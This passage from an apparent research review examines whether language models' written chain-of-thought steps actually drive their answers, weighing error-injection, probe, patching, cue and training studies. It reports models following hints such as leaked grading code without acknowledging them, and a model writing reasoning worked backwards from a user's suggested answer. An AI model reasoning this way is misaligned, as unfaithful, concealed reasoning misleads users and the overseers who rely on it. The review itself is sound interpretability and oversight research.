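| BBH | 57.9% | 40.9% | 40.1% | 65.5% |

Both models followed errors more often on the sets where they were less accurate, and Llama followed them more often than Gemma on every set. Jia and Mu conclude that chains of thought change from decorative to "load-bearing" as problems become harder for the model.

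These averages don't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of error type. Each error in the GSM8K solutions was a changed number or arithmetic operation. The errors in BBH and MMLU were five kinds of false statement, such as declaring a wrong option correct or ruling out the right one. All five kinds misled Gemma more often on BBH than on MMLU, by 13 to 24 percentage points. The rates also varied among 29 MMLU subjects with the same four-option format, from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in "global facts".

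To separate difficulty from the type of error, Jia and Mu added false statements to GSM8K solutions and changed numbers in BBH's multistep arithmetic problems. Gemma followed the errors this often:

| Type of error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

The harder problems raised the rate for changed numbers by about 61 percentage points. The size of the change hardly mattered. On multistep arithmetic, Gemma followed 68.1% of errors that added 1 to a number and 64.5% of errors that more than doubled it.

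The researchers then fitted a regression to 28,584 continuations from all the experiments. It used the type of error and the difficulty of the problem to predict whether Gemma would follow the error. Difficulty had four levels: GSM8K, MMLU, most of BBH, and multistep arithmetic. Deviance measures how badly the predictions fit the data. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the deviance that the regression explained, the type of error for 0.8%, and the interaction between them for 0.4%.

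The 98.8% is a share of only the deviance that the regression explained, which was about 11% of the total, judging by the sample size and the overall rate of error propagation. Most of the variation in whether Gemma followed an error came from other sources, including chance and differences between problems at the same level.

The share also depends on which problems the researchers chose. They combined some of the easiest available with some of the hardest, which raised the share explained by difficulty. If they had used only multistep arithmetic, the type of error would have explained the whole difference between 18.6% and 64.5%. Even in the two-by-two table, the type of error made a 46-point difference on the hard problems, while difficulty made only a 12-point difference for false statements.

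The regression does not show this because its hardest level contains only changed numbers, according to the paper's appendix. The false statements about the same arithmetic problems were apparently included in the general BBH level. The regression therefore counts the high rate of 64.5% as an effect of difficulty, although it was specific to one type of error.

The order in which the factors enter the regression matters less. Entering difficulty first lowers its share to 96.7% and raises the error type's share to 2.9%. But the difficulty levels are essentially dataset names, so in either order difficulty's share includes the effects of any other differences between the datasets, such as subject, answer format or length.

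### What following an error shows

Human labels weaken the contrast between MMLU and BBH. Two people labelled 60 continuations drawn at random from all three sets and judged that Gemma had followed the error to a wrong answer in 24% of the BBH cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The automatic scoring had marked some right answers as wrong when the answer was a word or an option letter. The annotators also checked a separate sample of BBH continuations that the scoring had counted as following the error, and agreed with 60% of those labels. Applying that rate to the original 40.9% gives about 25%, which is consistent with the first check.

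The datasets stay in the same order, with human rates of 0% for GSM8K and 15% for MMLU, but the sample is so small that the remaining gap between MMLU and BBH could easily be chance. Jia and Mu regard the differences among MMLU subjects as their cleanest evidence.

Those differences may have another explanation. "Global facts" consists mainly of questions about world statistics, which a model has to recall, so working through steps is unlikely to help much. Yet this subject had the highest rate of error propagation. That rate comes from only 54 continuations, possibly from as few as four questions, so the subject's true rate may not be the highest. Even so, a recall subject would be unlikely to rank near the top if models followed errors only when they needed the steps to work out the answer.

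Uncertainty would explain why errors propagated more often in harder subjects. Suppose a model can answer some four-option questions and picks an option at random on the rest. In college mathematics, where Gemma's accuracy was 36%, it would be able to answer about 15% of the questions and would guess another 21% correctly, so nearly 60% of its right answers would be lucky guesses. In high-school psychology, where its accuracy was 93%, only about 2.5% would be. Jia and Mu kept only solutions that had reached the right answer, so the sample for a hard subject would contain many lucky guesses. A confident false statement might easily change a guess, whether or not the model had used its earlier steps. The rates of error propagation were 52.2% in college mathematics and 7.5% in psychology, roughly the pattern expected from guessing alone.

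Jia and Mu found some evidence that the planted text itself had an effect. Continuations that followed an error reused more of the planted step's new words than those that bypassed it, but in MMLU the shares were only 3.8% and 1.9%. A stronger test would replace the step with a correct one in different words and measure how often the answer changed. If it changed nearly as often as it did after a planted error, the changes after errors would show mainly that the original answers were unstable.

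The low rate on GSM8K is misleading in the opposite direction, because Gemma probably needed to write on many problems where it didn't follow the error. The small Qwen model in Garcia's experiments could rarely solve similar problems without writing, though Gemma is larger and may do better. Jia and Mu instead attribute the low rate to arithmetic shortcuts that let the model reach the answer without consulting its written steps.

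The continuation test lets the model keep writing after a step is damaged, so the model only has to redo that step. It may need to work through the problem in writing without depending on what any single step originally said. The test is sensitive to how hard the whole problem is and, separately, to how easily the model can redo a step.

This also explains why accuracy alone predicts the results poorly. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K was close to Gemma's on BBH (55.3% and 57.9%), but Llama followed 12.4% of errors, while Gemma followed 40.9%, or about a quarter after correcting for the scoring errors. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.5% on GSM8K and followed 5.1% of errors. On word problems, models seem to recover from errors fairly well even when they often get the problems wrong.

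Jia and Mu measured difficulty by accuracy with written reasoning, but the argument concerns what a model can do without it. A model might score 90% on two sets of problems when it reasons in writing, but 85% on one and 10% on the other when it answers directly. The two sets are equally difficult by their measure, although the model needs written reasoning for only one of them.

### Contrasts between easy and hard benchmarks

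Boppana and colleagues did not plant errors in their experiments, so uncertainty about a false statement can't explain their results. For DeepSeek-R1, their performativity measure was 0.417 on general knowledge questions and 0.012 on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Using forced answers instead of the probe gave almost the same contrast, 0.505 and 0.010.

The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 and 0.227. On the science questions, its activations still indicated the answer well before its text did. Either these questions were easier for this model, or the amount a model writes after reaching an answer depends on more than difficulty. The two benchmarks also differ in more than difficulty, because the general knowledge questions mostly require recall and the science questions often require several steps of reasoning. Comparing easy calculations with obscure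 facts would help separate difficulty from the need to reason, but neither benchmark isolates these kinds of questions.

Du and colleagues compared six sets of mathematics problems. Qwen3 models' solutions to AIME problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, meaning a step that changes the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Their solutions to the easier sets, GSM8K and MATH-500, were less likely to contain one.

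This supports the hypothesis, but part of the pattern follows from the measurement. A model that is almost certain to reach its final answer when it starts writing has little room for large gains. Long solutions are also more likely to include a large change, even if the same share of their steps matters. If each step independently had a 2% chance of being consequential, a 30-step solution would have a 45% chance of containing at least one consequential step, and a 100-step solution would have an 87% chance.

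The results show that a model's answer to a hard problem is often not yet determined when it starts to write. They show less about easy problems, because this measure misses steps that a reliable model always writes.

### Difficulty or model family

Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the commitment boundary depended more on the model family than on the task, and they contrast this with the results of Boppana's group.

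The two studies used very different samples. Scalena's group excluded problems that the model could solve unaided and those where reasoning added little to its confidence. These are largely the cases in which the difficulty hypothesis predicts decorative steps.

For example, suppose a model can answer 80% of an easy set and 10% of a hard set without reasoning, and the boundary for those problems is counted as 0%. Suppose its answers to all the other problems settle halfway through the chain. The average boundary is then 10% for the easy set and 45% for the hard set. Removing the problems the model could answer without reasoning raises the average to 50% for both sets, which hides the large effect of difficulty.

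Even after this selection, GPT-OSS-20B's boundary varied by 25 points from one dataset to another, more than the 20 points between its earliest average and Gemma's latest. Scalena's group also suggest that more complex tasks may involve less performative reasoning because models spend more of the chain choosing between answers. Boppana and colleagues reached a similar conclusion.

The difference between families is probably real. When a problem is hard enough that a model needs some reasoning, the model's family influences how much it writes before and after reaching an answer. Whether it needs reasoning at all depends partly on the problem's difficulty. To find out whether family or difficulty has the larger effect on the number of decorative steps, a study would have to include problems that models can solve without chain-of-thought.

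### When a problem is too hard

The argument that a model needs written steps applies to problems it can solve by writing them. If a problem is too hard for the model even with written reasoning, a right answer can't have come from the steps. The steps may still lead the model to a particular wrong answer, or the model may write something that looks like reasoning and then guess. Steps that do no causal work could therefore be common on both the easiest and the hardest problems, and steps could matter most on problems in between.

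Boppana and colleagues left smaller models' answers to the graduate-level science questions out of their analysis because the questions were so difficult that the models' choices concentrated on particular options. If a model tends to choose the same letter whatever the question, its reasoning about the science probably has little effect on its choice.

Du and colleagues examined wrong answers to mathematics problems. With thinking mode off, Qwen3 models were almost never committed to a wrong answer from the start, and in 48% to 56% of cases a single step accounted for at least half of the shift towards it. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model on AIME and GSM8K, that step was often the one that stated the answer. They suggest that the model often produces a wrong answer at the very end instead of building towards it. If so, much of the earlier text would have had little influence on which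 wrong answer it gave.

With thinking mode on, the same small model approached its wrong answers gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%, so its reasoning usually affected the wrong answer it reached. A wrong answer alone is not evidence that the steps did no causal work, and the way a model fails seems to depend on how it reasons.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup-chain experiment seems to give the clearest case of steps having less effect on the answer as problems get harder. For Qwen3-1.7B, patching a written name led to the predicted answer 68.4% of the time in chains of two lookups but only 29.7% in chains of six. For Qwen3-4B, patching led to the predicted answer 75% to 79% of the time at every length. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that steps become decorative on harder problems for the weaker model but not for the stronger one.

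One reason to doubt that reading is that after a patch to an early step, the model must get every remaining lookup right to reach the predicted answer. Suppose the smaller model gets each lookup right 80% of the time, and patches are equally common at every step. A patch that takes effect would then lead to the predicted answer 90% of the time in chains of two lookups and 61% in chains of six. If patches took effect equally often at both lengths, the measured rate would fall from 68% to about 47%. Mistakes after the patch could therefore explain about half of the decline.

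It is also unclear how the smaller model could have reached its right answers without using its steps. The names were invented, so it couldn't have remembered the facts, and much larger models fail at six-step tasks of another kind when they can't write out their steps. It is more likely that the patch left traces of the original name, which caused at least some of the remaining decline. When the researchers edited the text instead of patching, the smaller model gave the predicted answer 9 to 19 percentage points more often.

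The sample may also affect the results, because the researchers used only runs with a correct answer in the required format. That left 120 of 250 runs for the smaller model and 224 of 250 for the larger one. The smaller model probably failed most often on long chains, so its result for six lookups may come from a small and unusual group of problems. It would help to know how often patches in these chains led to some other wrong answer and how often they left the answer unchanged, since only an unchanged answer could suggest that the model had ignored the step.

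Older results from Lanham and colleagues fit the idea of a peak in the middle somewhat better. They measured how often removing the chain of thought changed the final answer in models of different sizes. On six of eight tasks, the answer changed more often for a model with 13 billion parameters than for any larger or smaller one. They suspected that the smaller models couldn't yet benefit from a chain of thought, since reasoning barely improved their accuracy.

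In the main experiments by Lanham and colleagues, the accuracy gained from reasoning was a poor guide to how much a model used its steps, so measuring that gain may not locate the middle range. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, the largest model's accuracy was 42% without reasoning and 43% with it. Yet on the test that cuts the reasoning short, its LogiQA answers depended on the chain more than its answers to any other task except algebra word problems. The steps can affect the answers considerably without improving accuracy, because reasoning can make about as many answers wrong as it corrects.

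### Conflicting results on model size

If difficulty relative to the model is what matters, a larger model should need its steps less often on the same problems. Some studies find this and others seem to find the reverse.

| Study | Models compared | What the researchers measured | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | One series of up to 175 billion parameters | Whether removing the whole chain changes the answer | Less reliance above 13 billion parameters |
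| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models distilled from it | How early a probe can predict the answer | Answers available earlier |
| Zhao and colleagues | Models from several developers | How much altering a step changes confidence in the answer | Fewer decorative steps |
| Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane | Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B | Whether patching a step leads to a predicted answer | More reliance on steps |

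Lanham's group ran the cleanest test of difficulty and model size. They asked models to add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits each. At each difficulty, larger models were more likely to give the same answer with and without written reasoning, and each model was more likely to do so on easier sums. Since the format stayed the same, the results can't come from a change of subject or answer options. But the test only measures whether a model needs its written reasoning, and a model that doesn't need it may still use it.

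In the DeepSeek-R1 family, the probes could also predict answers to general knowledge questions earlier in the chains of larger models. Models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results, so most of the difference was between the smallest model, this middle group and the full DeepSeek-R1. The full model was also trained differently from the others, so size may not be the only cause.

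Du and colleagues found something that looks similar on mathematics problems. The share of solutions that were likely to succeed from the first step rose from 25% for Qwen3-1.7B to 39% for Qwen3-8B. This likelihood is the chance of success when the model goes on to write out a solution, so Du and colleagues go too far in describing such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. A larger model may just carry out the steps it needs more reliably.

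The finding that larger models write a smaller share of decorative steps on MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark, conflicts less with these results than it seems to, because that share also depends on how many steps a model writes. Suppose a small model writes 40 steps for a problem, 16 of which affect its answer, and a large model writes 10, 7 of which do. The decorative share is then 60% for the small model and 30% for the large one, but the large model might still be able to solve many more of the problems without writing any steps.

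The scoring method could also give higher scores to larger models' steps. In Zhao and colleagues' test, an early step can score near zero because the model has to answer before finishing the problem. A more capable model can probably complete more of the remaining steps in its activations, so altering the early step would change its answer immediately.

Both Qwen3 models in the lookup experiment are far smaller than the 13 billion parameters at which reliance peaked in Lanham's study, so the larger one's greater reliance is compatible with a peak at some intermediate level of ability. But models and training have changed a great deal since 2023, so there is no reason to expect the peak to still be at that size.

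Size doesn't fully account for the results of Zhao and colleagues either. Kimi-K2.6 had a larger share of decorative steps than the much smaller Nemotron3-Super-120B, but the two models come from different developers and learned to reason from different data, so training could explain the difference as well as size could.

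## Prompts that fix the answer before the reasoning starts

A model's answer can settle early even on a problem that isn't easy for it. The same question can come with a suggested answer, evidence that points in one direction or several, or instructions about how to reason, and each of these can change how much the written steps affect the answer.

### A suggested answer

Du and colleagues tested how a suggested answer affects a model's moral judgements. They chose 100 posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. Readers had clearly judged each poster to be in the wrong. Qwen3-1.7B, with its thinking mode on, judged each post with and without a cue, a sentence saying that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong.

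The researchers then measured each step's advantage, meaning how much it changed the chance of the final answer. The share of responses with at least one consequential step was 58% without the cue and 15% with it. The share of consequential steps fell from 5.0% to 1.4%, while the average response shortened slightly, from 18.9 steps to 16.4. In one example with the cue, the model weighed both sides at length, but its chance of siding with the author was close to 100% throughout.

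The cue also changed many of the answers, raising the number that agreed with the expert from 37 to 95. Du's group therefore looked separately at the 37 cases in which the model agreed with the expert without the cue, and found that adding it made consequential steps much rarer there too. So the cue can settle an answer early even when it doesn't change the answer. In the five cases where the model didn't follow the cue, its reasoning looked much the same with and without it, but five is too few to support a conclusion.

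These results show that the answer was largely predictable before the first step, but not whether the model used the reasoning it then wrote. With the cue, it may have reliably written arguments in the author's favour and then relied on them, which advantage can't detect. To find out, researchers would have to replace those arguments with opposing ones and see whether the answer changed. An extra sentence could also lower advantage for good reasons. A fact that clearly excused the author, for example, would have made the answer just as predictable.

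### Whether the model mentions the cue

Most experiments with cues have tested whether a model's stated reasoning mentions the cues it used. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), the cue was the position of the correct option in the worked examples. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended this approach to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and what looked like leaked grading code. The models often switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

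Redwood Research repeated the experiment in 2026 with thirty models, all of which still followed some wrong hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never followed a user's wrong opinion but followed leaked grading code much more often. All thirty models were more likely to acknowledge wrong hints than correct ones.

Estimates of how often models acknowledge hints vary widely. For DeepSeek-R1, Chen's group reported 39%, while Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) found 74.8%, perhaps because its hints were more explicit and its judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. Redwood Research also found that the choice of judge mattered. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the figure was close to Chen's, but the newer Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same transcripts considerably more faithful.

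None of these figures measures how much the reasoning affects the answer, because a model can leave out a hint and still need its reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* tested this with three small models. When a hint changed their answer, they failed to mention it at least 80% of the time. The researchers then replaced the whole chain of thought in these cases with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. Where the answer changed, the reasoning had omitted the hint but still affected the answer.

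The reverse also happens. In Du's example, the model wrote that the expert thought the author was not in the wrong, so the answer would be B, but no sentence in the response was consequential, including that one. The response would count as honest under a test of acknowledgement, even though its steps would count as uninformative under a test of advantage.

### Working backwards from the answer

A suggested answer can also determine what a model writes in its intermediate steps. Anthropic researchers saw Claude 3.5 Haiku compute the square root of 64, but found no trace of the calculation it reported for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't work out directly. They also gave it the cosine problem with a suggested answer.

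In this version, the user claimed to have worked out the problem by hand and gotten 4. The problem involved multiplying the cosine by 5, and Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Its activations showed that it had gotten 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for these numbers or for dividing by 5, Claude became less likely to write 0.8.

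They also changed the user's suggested answer. On the cosine problem, Claude's reasoning consistently led to the new suggestion. On the square root problem, Claude always found that the square root of 64 was 8, whatever the user had suggested.

The written 0.8 misrepresents where the answer came from, but Claude may still have used it. Claude might have multiplied the 0.8 by 5, or it might have copied the 4 from the prompt. Changing 0.8 to 0.6 in the text would help tell these apart, because a model that used the step should then answer 3. The researchers' interventions show how Claude produced the step, but not how much the step affected what came next.

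Other researchers have pushed models towards an answer by altering the models' activations instead of the prompt. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a probe could often predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would use an external tool. Shifting the activations reversed this decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model's reasoning often justified the new decision. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* reports similar results from steering models towards one of several options. Such post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that required step-by-step mathematics.

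### When reasoning overcomes a cue

The difference between mathematics and other questions also appears with ordinary cues. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) tested Tulu, an open language model, on questions that it answered correctly without a cue. The researchers added "I think the answer is X" to the prompt and measured how often the model changed its answer to X, when it answered immediately and when it reasoned first. They ran the test after preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between responses, and again after reinforcement learning on checked answers.

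| Questions and training stage | Gave in when answering immediately | Gave in after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, after preference training | 79% | 19% |
| Arithmetic, after reinforcement learning | 90% | 1% |
| Knowledge, after preference training | 88% | 63% |
| Knowledge, after reinforcement learning | 96% | 65% |

On arithmetic, writing out the chain usually prevented the model from adopting the suggested answer, so the chain as a whole must have had a large causal effect. Writing it out helped much less on knowledge questions. A calculation can produce a result that contradicts the suggestion, whereas trying to recall a fact may produce little that does. The moral judgements in Du's experiment also involved no calculation that could be used to check the expert's opinion, so a cue would probably have less effect on the steps in an arithmetic problem.

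In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found a similar pattern in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models resisted hints most often on algebra word problems and switched to the hinted answer far more often on commonsense questions. The most effective hint was an inserted earlier reply in which the model seemed to have already chosen an answer, followed by a request to explain its reasoning. An expert's opinion had less effect, and an answer hidden in metadata had the least.

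Before a model wrote any reasoning, Mirtaheri and Belkin could predict from its activations whether it would switch to the hinted answer. Their probes predicted this about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model, did after reading the whole chain. So a model's susceptibility to a hint is often detectable in advance. But a model could be susceptible because it is unsure of the answer, and in that case what it goes on to write might also easily sway it.

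### Biases without a planted cue

The wording of an ordinary question can also favour one answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare the same two things in both orders. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and then whether the salt flat is south of the river. The model answered "no" to the first question 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time. It reasoned correctly about the two hemispheres in one response to the first question, but in one response to the second it argued that "south of" isn't meaningful for places so far apart.

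The researchers tested 4,834 such pairs. They called a pair unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general bias towards "yes" or "no" on that type of comparison. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the names might instead change which facts a model recalls. They consider a bias more likely, partly because probes could detect some of it before the reasoning began. The pattern was also systematic, with models sometimes keeping to the same facts in one version of a question but changing them in the other.

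Even if the models were biased towards particular answers, the steps may still have determined what they answered. Models often gave different release dates for the same film depending on how the question was phrased. Suppose a bias towards "no" makes a model write the wrong year, and the model then compares the two release years and answers "no". The bias would have acted through the written year, and correcting that year might change the answer.

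*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested more directly whether models needed their reasoning when the prompt contained no planted cue. Removing the reasoning changed no more than 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Replacing it with incorrect reasoning changed answers more often. On questions about spotting anachronisms, where reasoning improved accuracy least, incorrect reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers. So a model can have an answer before it reasons and still change it in response to incorrect reasoning.

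How strongly a model favours an answer before it reasons probably matters as well. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models with a strong initial belief mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, while unfaithful reasoning was more common when the belief was weak. This is further evidence that reasoning can be unfaithful without being decorative.

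### Evidence that points both ways

If one piece of evidence settles a question, a model may not need to reason about it. Basu and Chakraborty tested this idea with four invented tasks of 100 examples each. The tasks were film reviews with a single telling word, reviews with conflicting signals (such as terrible acting but a beautiful story), classification problems with three independent features, and arithmetic problems with three or four operations in sequence. To measure how necessary the model's reasoning steps were, they deleted one step at a time.

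| Task | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Opus | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cue | 8% | 3% | 18% | 100% |
| Conflicting cues | 28% | 35% | 30% | 99% |
| Several features | 7% | 11% | 35% | 66% |
| Sequential sums | 18% | 7% | 43% | 98% |

Conflicting cues raised necessity to between 28% and 35% in three of the models. Sequential sums raised it that far only in GPT-OSS-120B. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that conflicting cues, rather than sequential calculations, lead models to reason genuinely. They also write that conflicting cues gave the highest necessity for all three models, but GPT-OSS-120B had higher necessity on sequential sums and on problems with several features.

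The test may also be more likely to rate a step as necessary when the cues conflict. A mixed review has no clear answer, so a small change to the text could easily switch the model's answer between "positive" and "negative". Deleting the sentence about the terrible acting, for example, leaves mostly favourable reasoning. In a sum, the line after the deleted one often repeats its result. The difference in necessity could therefore come from unstable answers in one task and repeated information in the other.

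MiniMax's 100% on reviews with one cue is also hard to interpret. It would mean that every step was needed to judge even the simplest reviews, yet on real film reviews, deleting a step changed this model's answer only 37% of the time. When asked to judge those reviews immediately, the model was right 0% to 1% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A score that low suggests that it often gave no usable answer, though Basu and Chakraborty, who tried three prompts, take it as proof that the model can't answer without reasoning. If the model also failed to give a usable answer after a deletion, that might have counted as a changed answer.

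The other three models give more useful evidence about what happens when a prompt demands reasoning on a trivial question. For reviews with one cue, deleting a step changed their answers only 3% to 18% of the time. The steps were probably redundant because the cue was still in the prompt.

### Asking the model to rely on its steps

Instructions to reason more carefully seem to have little effect on how much a model depends on each step. Basu and Chakraborty asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. On 100 film reviews, necessity was 15.4%, compared with 14.1% under the standard prompt. The standard prompt gave 11.9% in another comparison, so its two results differed by more than the 1.3 percentage points the new instruction appeared to add.

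These percentages are shares of all steps, and the instruction raised the average number of steps per response from 12.3 to 17.6. Multiplying the average share by the average number of steps gives about 2.7 necessary steps per response with the instruction and 1.7 without it. The model may have written more steps that mattered as well as more that didn't. The experiment is too small to confirm this, but it doesn't show that the instruction had no effect.

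A different instruction, to go through the main signs of sentiment one by one, raised necessity from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. When a model's answers are less certain, they tend to change more often after a deletion, so the higher necessity may not mean that the reasoning improved.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested instructions in tasks where the written steps fully determine the right answer. In one task, a model marks a chemistry answer against a checklist and gives a total score. Changing an item on the checklist should change the total by a known amount. The researchers either told the model nothing about such edits or told it that the edited material was the most authoritative evidence, even if it contradicted common sense. The table shows how often the final answer matched the written material both before and after an edit.

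| Task | Qwen3-8B, standard prompt | Qwen3-8B, strongest prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, standard prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking chemistry answers | 52% | 63% | 27% | 17% |
| Checking facts | 31% | 21% | 26% | 35% |
| Checking claims against a table | 19% | 19% | 17% | 9% |
| Predicting a program's output | 30% | 30% | 22% | 25% |

The strongest instruction helped in some cases and hurt in others. Making the model pass its checklist to a tool that calculated the result worked much better. The gap between how often the answer matched the checklist before an edit and how often it matched both before and after mostly fell below 3 percentage points. Because the tool uses only what the model gives it, the model can no longer work out the final answer directly from the question. This design makes the answer depend on the checklist, but it doesn't show that the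 model would have used the checklist without the tool.

### Answer order, length and worked examples

If a prompt asks for the answer first, the explanation that follows cannot affect that answer, because the model has already written it. This is true of all the model's reasoning only if it did none before replying. Many reasoning models write a chain of thought before their visible reply, and changing the order of the reply may leave that chain intact.

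To isolate the effect of order, researchers need prompts that differ only in order. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) uses such a pair, asking models either to think and then act or to decide and then explain, with the same task description and scoring. Other studies have measured how answer order affects accuracy. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), asking for the conclusion first removed the benefit of a structured reasoning prompt, but the study used only one puzzle. *CausalSpatial* (2026) found no consistent change in accuracy on questions about physical scenes. Order probably affects accuracy only when a model would otherwise have used its reasoning to find the answer.

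A prompt that asks the model to state its answer at the end of the reasoning may also reduce the influence of the steps before it. Garcia added an answer line to 60 solutions that had none and left the steps unchanged. A correct line raised accuracy from 17% to 57%. With a wrong line, the model never gave the right answer and copied the wrong one 62% of the time.

The evidence on requested length comes from experiments designed to test other things. Asking DeepSeek to justify each step made its reasoning about 40% longer, with little change in the share of necessary steps. Arcuschin and colleagues raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens and found slightly more unfaithful pairs. On some of these questions, the model declined to answer with the smaller budget but invented reasons for an answer with the larger one. A model asked for twenty steps on a three-step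 problem would likely write many unnecessary ones, but testing this would require varying only the requested length.

Worked examples present a different problem, because their apparent benefit depends on the baseline. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, point out that models often reason in writing even when asked for only an answer. Of 20 published comparisons, 16 did nothing to prevent this. The researchers therefore began the answer for the model and cut off the output after a few words. The most accurate of their 36 models gained 2.7 percentage points from chain-of-thought prompting when the baseline was answers it had been asked to give directly, but 16.0 points when the baseline was answers it had been forced to give directly.

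The same change of baseline reversed the measured effect of giving a model five worked examples in arithmetic. This shows that a model can seem not to need its reasoning because it was still reasoning in the comparison condition. These are differences in accuracy, so they don't show whether examples make individual steps more or less important.

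## How training changes the use of written steps

Models often reason in writing even when a prompt tells them to answer at once, because their developers trained them to reason. Studies disagree about how this training affects the steps. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that individual steps matter only in models trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) reports that adding this kind of training lowers reasoning faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points. *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) finds that models trained by reinforcement learning rely on their reasoning, while distilled models tend to recall an answer and then justify it.

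Much of the disagreement arises because the three groups used different tests and didn't always sort models correctly by training method.

### What a reward for right answers favours

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. The reward had one part for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning in the right format. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, and the training procedure compared the reward *r* of each response with the others:

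Relative reward = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right response about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Each of these values applies to the whole response, so if a right response contains a calculation that the answer depended on and a check that had no effect on it, training makes both more likely.

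Over many responses, training should reinforce useful steps, because they appear more often in right responses than in wrong ones. Useless steps are neither reinforced nor discouraged on average, so training doesn't consistently push the model to drop them. If all 16 responses to an easy question are right, they get equal rewards and the model learns nothing from them, so any unnecessary steps it writes for that question are likely to persist.

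R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses also grew steadily longer, with more checks and alternative solutions, although the reward didn't depend on length. Some of the extra text probably helped, but accuracy could have risen just as much if only a few of the new steps mattered.

### Sixteen models and three modes

Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 models on up to six tasks. The table shows how often deleting a step changed the answer for twelve of the models, and how the researchers grouped them.

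| Model | Researchers' grouping | Film reviews | School word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Reinforcement learning | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | Reinforcement learning | 39.8% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B version | Reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | Thinking only | 6.4% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Thinking only | – | 53.7% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | Thinking only | 1.4% | 15.7% |
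| Grok-4, non-reasoning mode | General-purpose | 7.2% | 6.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | General-purpose | 37.1% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General-purpose | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General-purpose | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General-purpose | 0.3% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | General-purpose | 0.1% | 8.8% |

They also measured how much accuracy each model gained from writing out its reasoning, and used both results to define three modes. In genuine reasoning, writing adds more than 20 percentage points of accuracy and more than 20% of the steps are necessary. In scaffolding, writing adds that much accuracy but fewer steps are necessary. In decoration, writing adds little accuracy and few steps are necessary.

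A model can use written steps differently on different tasks. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of word problems when it answered directly and 96% when it reasoned in writing, but only 1.4% of its steps were necessary, so its reasoning on these problems counted as scaffolding. On news classification, its reasoning counted as genuine. Of 22 pairings of a model with a task, seven were genuine, six were scaffolding and nine were decoration.

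In every pairing where the steps were necessary, accuracy also rose. Basu and Chakraborty say this supports their scheme because, they argue, steps that matter must help. But in Lanham and colleagues' experiments, answers to the LogiQA questions depended heavily on the reasoning even though accuracy rose by only one point. Basu and Chakraborty probably found no case of necessary steps without a gain because they tested few pairings. The scaffolding category is also doubtful, since overdetermination would produce the same results.

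### Which models had reinforcement learning

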